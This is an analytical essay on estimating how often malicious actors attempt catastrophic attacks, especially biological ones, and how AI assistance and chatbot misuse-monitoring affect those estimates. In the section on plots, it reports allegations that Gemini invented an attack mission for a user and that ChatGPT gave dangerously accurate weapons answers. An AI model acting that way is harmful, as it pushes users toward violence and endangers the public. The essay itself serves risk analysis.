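# Estimating how many attacks malicious actors will attempt, and what the number means for catastrophic risk

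## How the number of attempts enters an estimate of catastrophic risk

The chance that terrorists, criminals or lone attackers will cause a catastrophe depends on how many attempts they make, how often an attempt succeeds, and how much harm a success does. The number of attempts is usually the least well known of these. Criminals attack computer networks so often that analysts can count hundreds of thousands of cases. But no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic with an engineered virus, and the public record holds only a handful of people who seem to have wanted to. Estimates of how many will try in future must therefore rely largely on analogy and judgement.

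The problem is pressing for people who decide how to release AI systems. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If a test does find that a system helps, decision-makers still have to estimate how much that help raises the risk. For example, Righetti (2025) asks in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* how much more likely a major epidemic becomes if an AI system enables 10% more people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise an influenza virus.

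Tests of whether AI helps novices with biology measure how well people do a task they have been given. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked through biology problems on a computer, some with large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and some with only the internet. The models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The non-profit Active Site ran a harder test, giving 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory. Four of those with AI models finished the core tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026). To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from such results, a decision-maker also needs to know how many people would choose to attempt the task.

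### From idea to success

In risk models of this kind, an *attempt* is a sustained effort to carry out an attack, whether or not it succeeds. The minimum effort that counts varies by model; in Righetti's, it is one month of work. The *attempt rate* is the expected number of attempts per year for a given kind of attack and group of actors. The *success probability* is the chance that one attempt achieves its intended release, intrusion or detonation. *Severity* is the harm a successful attack does, measured in deaths or money. If an attacker releases a virus as planned but it then dies out, the attack counts as a success with low severity.

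Attempts are the middle stage of a sequence in which fewer people reach each stage than the one before. Many people have the idea of an attack. Fewer form a plot, with a method and a target, and fewer still work on it long enough to count as attempting it. Some of those reach the attack stage, meaning they use the weapon, and only some attacks succeed. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo reached the attack stage with a biological agent when it sprayed botulinum, but the spraying failed. After several such failures, the group made the nerve agent sarin instead.

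A University of Maryland database of violent non-state actors lists 581 attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The actors succeeded in 263 of them, or 45%. Among individuals who sought biological agents, the figure was 10 out of 48. Righetti, who uses these counts, warns that they probably overstate the success rate, because successes are easier to observe than failures. Actors who obtain a weapon may also fail to use it.

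The number of attempts depends a good deal on the minimum effort that counts as one. Righetti judges that of the people who would spend a month on a biological attack, about 32% would continue for three months and 16% for six. If 100 people each spend at least a month and one of them succeeds after eight months, a one-month minimum gives 100 attempts with a 1% success probability, and a six-month minimum gives 16 attempts with a success probability of about 6%. Both descriptions are correct and imply one success, but an analyst who combined the 100 attempts from one study with the 6% from another would predict six successes.

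### The basic equation

Write λ (the Greek letter lambda) for the attempt rate, *s* for the success probability and *h* for severity. Then:

expected yearly harm = Σ (λ × *s* × *h*)

The Σ means that the analyst multiplies the terms separately for each kind of actor and attack, then adds up the results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation for both cyberattacks and biological attacks, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses the same three terms for catastrophic terrorism. Other models use more factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has four, with separate factors for the number of actors and the number of attempts, and Righetti's model of bioterrorism has six.

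Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm an AI system adds by calculating the sum with and without the system and taking the difference. The system may change any of the terms without changing the others. Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI help with planning is likely to raise both the attempt rate and the success rate of terrorist attacks. They think the spread of skills out of war zones would probably raise only the success rate.

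When an attack has several steps that must all succeed, its success probability, *s*, is the product of the chances of passing each step. If an attacker has a 50% chance of passing the first step, 10% for the second and 40% for the third, *s* is 2%, and help that doubles the second figure doubles *s* to 4%. Each figure must be the chance of passing that step *given* success at the earlier ones. Someone who has completed a difficult laboratory procedure is probably more capable and more determined than the average person who starts, and so more likely to pass the remaining steps. Multiplying population averages would therefore underestimate *s*. Anterola and colleagues point out that treating a step as a single obstacle when there are several ways around it also underestimates *s*.

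The separate sums matter because actors differ so much. In a made-up case, experts make one attempt every ten years and succeed half the time, while novices make ten attempts a year and succeed once in a thousand. The experts contribute 0.05 expected successes a year and the novices 0.01, for a total of 0.06. Multiplying the combined 10.1 attempts a year by the average success probability of about 0.6% gives the same total. But if the number of novice attempts doubles, the true total rises by only a sixth, to 0.07, while the pooled estimate nearly doubles, to about 0.12, because it applies an average raised by the experts' success rate to the additional novice attempts.

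Righetti's estimates for the world without further help from AI show something like this pattern. Righetti counts roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology who could afford the equipment, 20 million people with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others, and puts the yearly chance of an attack with a synthesised virus at about 0.35% from the biologists, 0.1% from the graduates and 0.05% from everyone else. The ranges are very wide (0.02% to 6% for the biologists), but on the central estimates the biologists, by far the smallest group, account for the most risk.

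Breaking an estimate down by kind of attack also separates catastrophes from ordinary losses. In an illustrative calculation, Anterola and colleagues estimated that a publicly available AI model with strong hacking ability could add about $68 billion a year in harm. About 73% of that came from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which are many small crimes, none of them close to catastrophic. The split depends on the authors' own assumptions, but any estimate of expected harm adds small and large events together, so someone worried about catastrophe needs to know how much of the total comes from each.

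### The Poisson model

Expected harm is an average, and for rare events people often want a probability instead: how likely is at least one successful attack? The usual tool is the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. If attempts arrive at rate λ, the chance of exactly *n* attempts in a year is exp(−λ) × λⁿ / *n*!, where exp is the exponential function. The chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible *n* gives exp(−λ*s*) as the chance of a year without a success. So:

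chance of at least one success in a year = 1 − exp(−λ*s*)

Over *T* years, λ*s* becomes λ*sT*.

Suppose malicious actors worldwide attempt some kind of attack twice a year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. Then λ*s* is 0.02, or one success every fifty years on average. The chance of at least one success in a given year is 1 − exp(−0.02), just under 2%. Over thirty years it is 1 − exp(−0.6), about 45%. If a success kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year, although in most years nobody dies. The other rows of the table change one input at a time.

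| Attempts per year (λ) | Success probability (*s*) | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance over thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.002 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.02 | 2% | 45% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.04 | 4% | 70% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 18% | 99.8% |

When λ*s* is small, the yearly chance of at least one success is almost equal to it, so doubling either λ or *s* roughly doubles the risk. The formula is uninformative for frequent attacks. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, and with that many attacks, at least one is practically certain to succeed. How many succeed and how bad the worst ones are matter instead.

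The thirty-year column is less reliable than the one-year column because it assumes that nothing changes for three decades. Terrorism tends to come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. A well-publicised attack may also inspire imitators, in which case attacks are not independent, as the formula assumes. The formula can easily include a changing rate by replacing λ*sT* with the sum of a separate λ*s* for each year, but this requires an estimate of the later rates.

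### Why the attempt rate is harder to know

A capability test measures all or part of *s*. It cannot measure the number of attempts, because the experimenters set that number when they decide how many participants to recruit. The Active Site trial's most relevant result on this question is perhaps an exploratory finding, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), that AI models lowered the barriers to starting a task, but the participants had already signed up to spend eight weeks in a laboratory. The trial also left out part of *s*, since nobody was trying to stop the participants. Righetti estimates success in the laboratory separately from success in the real world for this reason.

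Tests of newer, more capable AI models still measure what the models can do, not how many people want to use them to do harm. Anthropic already treats several of its Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons, as MCNAIR noted in a September 2026 review of the company's risk assessment. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, graders estimated that expert teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their biological work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, according to figures thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

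Researchers can't measure the attempt rate, λ, by experiment, as they can measure *s* in a laboratory trial, because nobody can randomly assign people to want a massacre. Observation is not much better, because police may keep a foiled plot quiet and a plotter who gives up leaves no trace. Public sources list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, yet some experts told Righetti that the true number of people intending to use it was above ten a year, more than thirty times as many. For rarer attacks, the record is too short to distinguish a one-in-a-hundred-year event from a one-in-a-thousand-year event. λ also probably depends on *s*, because a person who expects to succeed within three months is more likely to start than one who expects a year of work and almost certain failure. Anterola and colleagues set out the full equation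 for biological attack, but they develop only the success probability and give the attempt rate no value.

Much of the public disagreement about AI and bioterrorism is about λ. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), the researcher David Manheim explains the rarity of terrorism by saying that "most people don't want to do terrorism". The same article quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who fears that if many malicious people gain an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Under the Poisson model with a steady rate, Amodei's claim is true whenever λ*s* is above zero, but the average wait is fifty years if λ*s* is 0.02 and five thousand years if it is 0.0002. If the method is so easy that *s* is close to 1, that difference comes from how many people try.

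### Four ways to estimate it

Researchers can estimate the number of attempts by counting recorded attacks and plots of a similar kind, which bases the estimate on real events but misses any that went unrecorded. Where the count is very small or zero, they can use statistical inference to work out which rates are compatible with so few events. A long quiet period is evidence against a high rate, but not proof that the rate is zero. Researchers can also multiply the size of a group by its *willingness rate*, the share of its members who would start an attempt in a given year. Finally, they can ask for estimates from specialists in biology or security and from superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

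The methods depend on one another, since a population model needs a willingness rate from another source, and their estimates can differ widely. Righetti estimated the yearly number of attempts per million people with science or engineering degrees. Past cases of terrorists seeking unconventional weapons gave about 0.01, and a comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents gave about 0.1. The specialists and superforecasters in Righetti's survey gave answers from 0.01 to 100. Righetti thought some of the highest answers came from people who had misread the question. Righetti gave more weight to the past cases and comparisons and settled on 0.03, with a 90% interval from 0.003 to 0.3.

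## What records of past attacks and plots count, and what they miss

The simplest way to estimate an attempt rate is to count past attempts and divide by the number of years, but it is hard to decide what to count. Some terrorism databases include only attacks, while others also include plots that never went beyond discussion. For biological weapons, that choice alone changes the count almost fivefold.

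### The main databases

The Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compiles, covers attacks with every kind of weapon. It records cases where non-state actors used or threatened illegal force to pursue a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear or coercion. Ouvry, a company that makes protective suits, found 201,183 events in 49 years of the data. Of these, 344 involved chemical weapons and 36 involved biological weapons, or about one biological attack in every 5,600 events.

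The GTD measures attacks better than attempts, because it may leave out plots that police foil or plotters abandon. A change in who collects the data can also look like a change in terrorism. One organisation collected the attacks from January 1998 to March 2008 and another then took over, according to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021). Funding has also been uncertain. START's *Message from the Global Terrorism Database Manager* (2019) explained that the centre needed short-term grants to finish the data for 2018. The GTD was still the centre's most-accessed dataset in 2025, according to START (2025), but the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) uses a different database, TerrorismTracker, which covers incidents reported in open sources since January 2007.

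A newer START dataset on the United States comes closer to counting attempts. According to START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook*, the dataset includes plots in which people took practical steps, such as recruiting accomplices or training, and leaves out people who only made threats.

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the main source is a separate START database of violent non-state actors. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) counts 593 events in it between 1990 and 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and the rest ended before an attempt. An event can be as little as a group discussing whether to seek an agent, as the database's creators explained in War on the Rocks. That is far less than the month of work that Righetti requires for an attempt. The public version dates from the end of 2024,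 according to START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, and shows only some of the variables.

Two other works deal only with biological cases. Seth Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (2001) collects case histories of criminals and terrorists. Carus found 14 twentieth-century cases in which terrorists were interested in a biological weapon, and in eight of them (57%) they acquired one. The book also covers a Chechen separatist leader who threatened to get biological weapons from a Soviet laboratory unless Russia released political prisoners. That threat shows interest but is hardly an attempt. Righetti cites the other work, a 2022 study by Tin and colleagues, as evidence that biological attacks are rare and that no terrorist has successfully used an infectious pathogen. "Infectious" must here mean able to spread from person to person, since the anthrax letters of 2001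 killed five people.

### What the Maryland figures measure

Righetti's 581 attempts come from a slightly earlier version of the START database. The table adds the counts for particular agents and actors:

| Cases | Attempts | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CBRN weapons | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Individuals, any agent | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Individuals, biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

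In Righetti's version, "successful" probably means that the actors used the agent or came close to using it, although Righetti describes the successes as cases in which they obtained a weapon. One would expect more actors to obtain an agent than to use it, since police arrest some people before they use it. But Binder's version, which has only 12 more cases in all, has 284 attacks and attempted attacks, 21 more than Righetti's successes. For biological agents the two counts almost agree, with 28 attacks in Binder's version and 26 successes in Righetti's.

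Neither meaning is the success probability that a risk model needs, because an attack can fail to release anything harmful. Of the 593 events, 48% reached an attack or attempted attack, about 27% seem to have injured someone with the agent, and at least 11% killed someone. An analyst could call any of these percentages the success rate. Binder counts 546 deaths, which is few for a 35-year record, though public sources do not give enough information to count the deaths from 28 attacks.

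Most of the cases have little in common with a lone attacker making a virus. Formal groups account for 64% of events, individuals for 14%, and small independent cells for 8%, with the rest unknown. At least 122 of the 284 attacks occurred during an active insurgency, in countries such as Iraq and Afghanistan, and Binder found very little sign that insurgents seriously pursued biological weapons. Of all events, 77% involve chemicals and 22%, or about 132 cases, involve biological agents.

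About half of those biological cases involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things, such as ricin from castor beans. Toxins harm only the people directly exposed to them. Nobody in the database has used or tried to use any other biological agent in an attack since 2011. Among the 48 cases of individuals seeking biological agents, Righetti found 13 that did not involve toxins, but even these people may not have wanted something transmissible. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person.

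It is harder still to tell how many deaths people intended. Rose Hadshar, who built a database of past cases that Righetti uses, judged which organisations would have pursued a pandemic agent between 1970 and 2024 if biology had made it feasible. Hadshar found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. The relevant count for a catastrophic biological attack may therefore be anywhere from one to seven organisations, depending on guesses about what they would have done if they had had the option.

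The estimated rate also depends on which years are counted. The START database averages 17 events a year over 35 years, but events have generally become rarer since about 2000, and no year after 2017 has had more than ten. All the attacks since 2021 took place in Ukraine and Russia. Using the 35-year average as the current rate would overstate what the public record now shows.

### One attempt or several

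Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, according to an estimate Righetti cites. Its biological work on anthrax and botulinum failed, possibly because its equipment was not sterile. It made sarin instead and used it to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

Aum's attacks could count as one attempt, by one organisation with one aim, or as two, a biological programme that failed and a chemical programme that succeeded. Each release could also count separately. START counts individual events, and its database has 27 attacks in Japan, most of them presumably by Aum. Over 35 years, the rate is 0.03 a year if there was one attempt and 0.8 if there were 27.

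Either figure can go into the basic equation if the success probability refers to the same unit. If a group makes *k* releases, each with an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Ten releases with a 5% chance each therefore give the whole programme about a 40% chance. But releases by one group are rarely independent. If Aum's material was harmless, spraying it ten times was no more likely to work than spraying it once. If an attempt means a sustained effort, as in Righetti's model, the fairest count is one failed biological attempt by Aum.

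Counting events separately also makes attacks look more frequent and more erratic than the number of attackers suggests. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group, and the database contains only two other Chinese events. These 22 events were plainly not independent attempts, so they violate an assumption of the Poisson model.

In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government anthrax researcher, had acted alone. The letters count as several attacks if each one is counted separately, but as one attempt by one person if the unit is a sustained effort. That attempt succeeded, because the anthrax reached people and killed them. If the FBI was right, Ivins already had professional skill and access to anthrax, so the case is evidence about what insiders can do and almost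 no evidence about what novices can do.

Whether such a case belongs in a terrorism database depends on the motive. START's main CBRN database leaves out incidents with criminal or personal motives unless there is some sign of ideology. This rule is sensible for studying terrorism but poor for estimating catastrophic risk, because a virus is just as dangerous if its maker has a grudge against an employer. Binder notes that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely uncommon and confined to criminal activity involving insiders. These insiders are the people an analyst is most likely to miss by counting only terrorists.

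### Why cases go missing

People who give up early are the hardest to count. The START database includes 32 plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, and in 12 of these they went on to plan a conventional attack. Binder thinks many successful bombers and gunmen may have first looked into CBRN weapons, though nobody has shown this. If so, databases list them under the weapon they finally used. Someone who reads about pathogens for a few weeks and loses interest will usually not appear in any record, although conversations with AI chatbots may now leave a trace.

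Police often know more than the public. The FBI acknowledged in a 2022 assessment, which Righetti quotes, that American law has no general requirement to report ideologically motivated crimes that state or local authorities handle themselves. START's researchers use only public sources and do not interview investigators.

Records of attacks and plots also depend on how open each country's courts are. In START's companion database of 541 people who used or sought CBRN weapons, 35% of those with a known location operated in the United States. Binder thinks the openness of the American justice system is a more likely explanation than Americans being more inclined to try such weapons. In many other countries, lone plotters may never be publicly identified. The sources also give no level of education for 393 of the 541 people, which makes it hard to say how many had scientific training.

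Cases also surface late. Smith and colleagues (2015), whom Righetti cites, found that lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations. Japanese authorities learned of Aum's biological attacks only after the subway attack. Some of the recent decline in recorded events may therefore disappear as old cases come to light. START's team has already added missed cases from as far back as 2000.

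The database contains signs that failures are missing. All 22 events with an anti-abortion motive are attacks. These attacks may have been easy, but it would be surprising if nobody with this motive had ever planned one and given up. Where the motive is unknown, 75% of events are attacks, probably because a plot abandoned by unidentified people goes unnoticed, unlike an attack. Among events involving Islamists, whom security services have watched closely, 35% are attacks.

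### The ricin undercount

Ricin gives the best indication of how large the gap between recorded and actual incidents might be. Righetti counts about eight American ricin incidents, or 0.3 a year, from a public list on Wikipedia. Some experts put the true rate above ten a year, which would mean more than 250 cases in 25 years.

START's data suggest that the public list is too short. Besides its main database, the centre has built a trial database of 71 purely criminal CBRN events, most of them from 2014 to 2023. About 20 involved ricin. Across the whole trial database, 62% of events took place in the United States. If the same was true of ricin, there were about 12 American ricin cases, most of them within a decade. That is around one a year, three to four times the rate from the public list. Anyone who used only START's main database would miss most of these cases. Binder notes that four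 of the five toxin attacks on American presidents since 2012 were unambiguously criminal, so the main database excludes them.

Published cases thus support multiplying the list by three or four. Multiplying it by thirty depends on the experts' impressions. They may know of unpublished investigations. They may also be counting people who wanted to use ricin but never made a sustained effort, since they gave Righetti an "intention rate", in which case part of the gap is a difference in definition.

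The multiplier for ricin may not apply to viruses. Ricin attracts amateurs, whom police may catch early. Someone setting up a small biology laboratory buys mostly ordinary equipment and might go unnoticed for longer. Officials discovered an illegal biological laboratory in Reedley, California, through a breach of building rules, and had not known beforehand what it was. But far fewer people can work with viruses, so even a large multiplier might add only a few cases.

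### When the errors cancel

Unrecorded failures make the attempt rate look too low and the success probability look too high. Suppose a database captures every success but only some of the failures, and the true number of attempts is *m* times the number recorded. Then the true attempt rate is *m* times the measured rate, and the true success probability is the measured probability divided by *m*. The expected number of successes, λ × *s*, stays the same. The table applies this to the 48 recorded cases of individuals seeking biological agents between 1993 and 2024, assuming the ten recorded successes are correct.

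| True attempts for each recorded one (*m*) | Attempts | Attempts per year | Success probability | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 1.5 | 21% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 144 | 4.5 | 7% | 0.3 |
| 30 | 1,440 | 45 | 0.7% | 0.3 |

If the database also misses some successes, the product is too low by the same share, so missing half of them halves it, however many failures are missing. This error is probably small for attacks that kill people, because deaths attract investigation, but a poisoning that doctors mistake for natural illness would add to it.

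The errors no longer cancel when the attempt rate and the success rate come from different sources. An analyst who accepted the experts' view of ricin might raise the attempt rate for all biological agents thirtyfold, to 45 a year, and keep the recorded success rate of 21%. That would give more than nine successes a year, compared with one every three years in the database.

Righetti's model is open to the opposite error. It takes the willingness rate largely from past cases and comparisons, but estimates success in the laboratory separately, from expert judgement and other evidence. If the past cases leave out nine attempts in ten, the model understates the risk by a factor of ten, because counting the missing attempts would not lower its success probability. Righetti accepts that many cases may be missing, but also thinks many of the recorded plotters would never have wanted to engineer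 a virus, and assumes the two roughly offset each other. This is a reasonable guess, but the offset is not mathematically guaranteed, as it is when the willingness rate and the success probability come from the same database.

Unrecorded failures matter even more if a new tool turns some failures into successes. Suppose an AI system would have made one in twenty failed attempts succeed. The records show ten successes and 38 failures, so the system would have added about two successes. If there were actually 1,440 attempts, 1,430 of them failed, and the system would have added more than seventy. The larger number is probably too high, since many of the people missing from the records would have given up whatever help they had. But two analysts who agree on how many past attacks succeeded can still disagree greatly about how many AI will add, because they assume different numbers of unrecorded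 failures.

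## What requests to AI systems and recent arrests show about intent

When someone asks a chatbot about poisons, the company that runs it may have a record, which its staff may see before any attack. AI companies can therefore observe people whom terrorism databases miss, including those who soon lose interest.

But a request takes only a minute and is far from an attempt. To estimate an attempt rate from a count of requests, an analyst needs to know what share of the people asking go on to make a sustained effort, and no company has published that share.

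### What the companies have disclosed

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the police. One of them had asked about ricin and then spoke of wanting to kill their parents, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's summary of the story.

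The figure of "hundreds" is hard to interpret because, as Pearl points out, the Journal did not fully explain how OpenAI found these users. According to Digi24, a spokeswoman said the company built a system in 2025 to identify people who might be seeking biological weapons, the same year these users came to light. The apparent surge may come partly from the new system and partly from an improved chatbot attracting more questions of every kind. People also asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions, and the Journal's sources could not tell whether these people were trying to make weapons or testing the chatbots' limits.

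OpenAI responded that it trains its models to refuse such requests and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags a conversation for trained staff, who read it in context and may dismiss it or ban the user. A smaller number of cases go to a deeper investigation, and some of those go to the police. OpenAI gives no numbers for any stage. The only figure for its police referrals, more than 200 in the third quarter of 2025 for illegal or violent uses of all kinds, is third-hand. It comes from HeadTopics' *KI im Dienste des Terrors*, which relies on a Daily Mail story about papers from a British public inquiry.

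Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much more detail but concerns different people. It describes five biological cases, including work on the chikungunya virus, bird flu and toxins. The users were working scientists, most with links to state programmes or institutions. Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm and linked none of them to terrorism. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science. The five cases therefore add almost nothing to an estimate of how many terrorists or lone attackers will try. They also don't show that no terrorists were asking, because Anthropic chose cases that were notable and new.

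Anthropic also concluded that its automated filters cannot reliably identify a user's intent in technical biology, where the same work can serve a vaccine or a weapon. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said that people rarely ask outright for a biological weapon (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign that an actor is not very sophisticated. If that is right, a count of explicit requests mostly includes people who are unlikely to succeed and misses the few who might.

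Another difficulty is that companies ban accounts, and several people can share one account or one person can hold several. In one of Anthropic's cases, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. In another, a banned operator returned within days and soon had subscriptions under new identities. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026 may therefore represent more or fewer than 832 people.

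### Plots in which attackers used chatbots

Court and police cases involve people who did plan or carry out an attack. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, found at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which the plotters used generative AI (*“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI*, October 2026). The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism counted 30 cases worldwide, with more than 70 deaths, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). An earlier count by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, cited by The New Republic, had five. These lists overlap, so adding them would count some attacks two or three times.

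The attacks these sources describe were conventional. In January 2025, a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT about explosives and tactics. That May, a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after allegedly using a chatbot to prepare a manifesto and a plan, according to tportal's *'Sretno i sigurno pucanje!'*. In November, a car bomb killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi. In 2026, police in Paris made arrests over an alleged plot against a museum or Jewish site, and police in Montreal made arrests over an alleged plot against a school. None of these people is known to have sought a biological weapon.

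Organised groups show a similar pattern. According to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*, the researcher Antonia Juelich carried out nearly 60 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who described using chatbots for explosives and attack planning. One faction used AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Some former members told Juelich that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but she concluded that its use of AI "remains conventional", as quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

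In most of these cases, AI seems to have changed how people attacked, but there is little sign that it affected whether they tried. Boko Haram was fighting long before chatbots existed, and Pearl says a good book on motocross would probably have helped the group as much as AI did. The Delhi bombers already belonged to a cell with its own engineer, who used YouTube as well as ChatGPT.

In two possible exceptions, the chatbot's role was emotional. Jaswant Singh Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion before breaking into Windsor Castle to kill the queen. Jonathan Gavalas went to Miami International Airport in September 2025 to attack a truck that did not exist. A lawsuit by the Gavalas family alleges that Google's Gemini invented the mission, while Google describes the conversations as a long role-play, according to The New Republic. If the family is right, Gavalas would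 not have attempted the attack without the chatbot. A filter for requests for help with an attack might well have missed this case, since the idea allegedly came from the chatbot.

Kempkey and colleagues are moderately confident that AI-assisted planning will probably raise the attempt rate, partly because of documented plots like these. The plots are better evidence that plotters are adopting AI than that attempts are increasing. Suppose there are 100 plots every year, and the share of plotters who use chatbots rises from 5% to 30%, as it might if they were adopting chatbots at the same rate as everyone else. The number of AI-assisted plots would then rise sixfold with no increase in attempts. Investigators have probably also become more likely to look for chatbot records after an arrest. To detect a real increase, researchers would need to compare the total number of plots over several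 years, whether or not they involved AI.

### From a request to an attempt

People ask chatbots about weapons for many reasons. Some are curious about something in the news, or are writing a novel or a thesis. Others want to see whether the chatbot will answer. Some are angry and fantasise about violence that they will never commit. A few are planning an attack, and fewer still go on to buy materials and do the work. Only planning and action are stages of the same process, so requests made for other reasons should not be counted as early steps towards an attack.

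Testers may account for a noticeable share of the worst-looking requests. Tech Against Terrorism sent almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models to see whether they would help terrorists. Researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. A company that doesn't know a tester is behind such an account may find it more alarming than the account of a real plotter who takes care to sound innocent. Pearl reads the Journal's story as strongly implying that the ChatGPT users were members of the public, not testers working for OpenAI, but that does not rule out testers from elsewhere.

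The table sets out how much is known about each step.

| Step | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| From request to flag | ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion prompts a day | How many OpenAI's software flags |
| From flag to ban | OpenAI banned hundreds of users over biological weapons and poisons | How many similar users its staff cleared |
| From ban to police | Perhaps 200 or more referrals in one quarter, for all kinds of crime | How many users OpenAI banned in that quarter |
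| From police referral to confirmed plot | No figure | How many of these users had made preparations |
| From plot to attack | 48% of the recorded events in START's CBRN database | The plots that nobody recorded |

The last row comes closest to a known conversion rate, but it applies only to people who were already discussing a weapon seriously enough to enter a database. Righetti's estimates of how many people would persist after the first month are judgements, and they also start long after the first question to a chatbot, so there is no conversion rate from the top of the table to the bottom.

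That gap is compatible with almost any attempt rate. Suppose 300 people a year ask a chatbot about biological weapons in a way that alarms the company's staff. If one in ten of them went on to spend a month on an attack, there would be 30 attempts a year, compared with 0.3 if one in a thousand did. Righetti's central willingness rate of 0.03 per million implies about 0.6 attempts a year among the 20 million people with science or engineering degrees. The companies' disclosures are consistent with that figure and with one fifty times higher.

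### The false-alarm calculation

Even a very accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people when plotters are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has one billion users and 100 of them are plotting an attack. A filter that flags 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else will produce 90 true flags and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 is a plotter.

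In general, if *p* is the share of users who are plotters, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of flagged users who are plotters = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The next table changes one of the invented inputs at a time.

| Case | True flags | False flags | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| The filter detects every plotter | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
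| False-alarm rate of one in a million | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 plotters instead of 100 | 9,000 | 100,000 | 8% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate, for example through human review, helps a lot, while better detection makes little difference. If staff clear 99% of the false flags and keep 90% of the true ones, 81 plotters and about 1,000 innocent users remain flagged. A second review might not do as well, because staff would be reading the same conversations and might repeat the same mistakes.

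Reviewers also miss some of the real threats that software flags. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account belonging to the person who later carried out the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that staff reviewed and banned the account, but saw no credible and imminent planning and did not refer it to the police. The company found a second account only after the police had named the attacker. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referral, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the first account if it were discovered today.

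The "hundreds" of users in the Journal's story are far fewer than 100,000. Either OpenAI's process had a much lower false-alarm rate than the hypothetical filter, or the figure counts only the users left after review, so the share of dangerous people among them could be much higher than one in 1,100. The share who are dangerous and interested in agents that spread from person to person could still be zero, because the only user the summaries describe as stating an intention to kill had asked about ricin, which does not spread that way.

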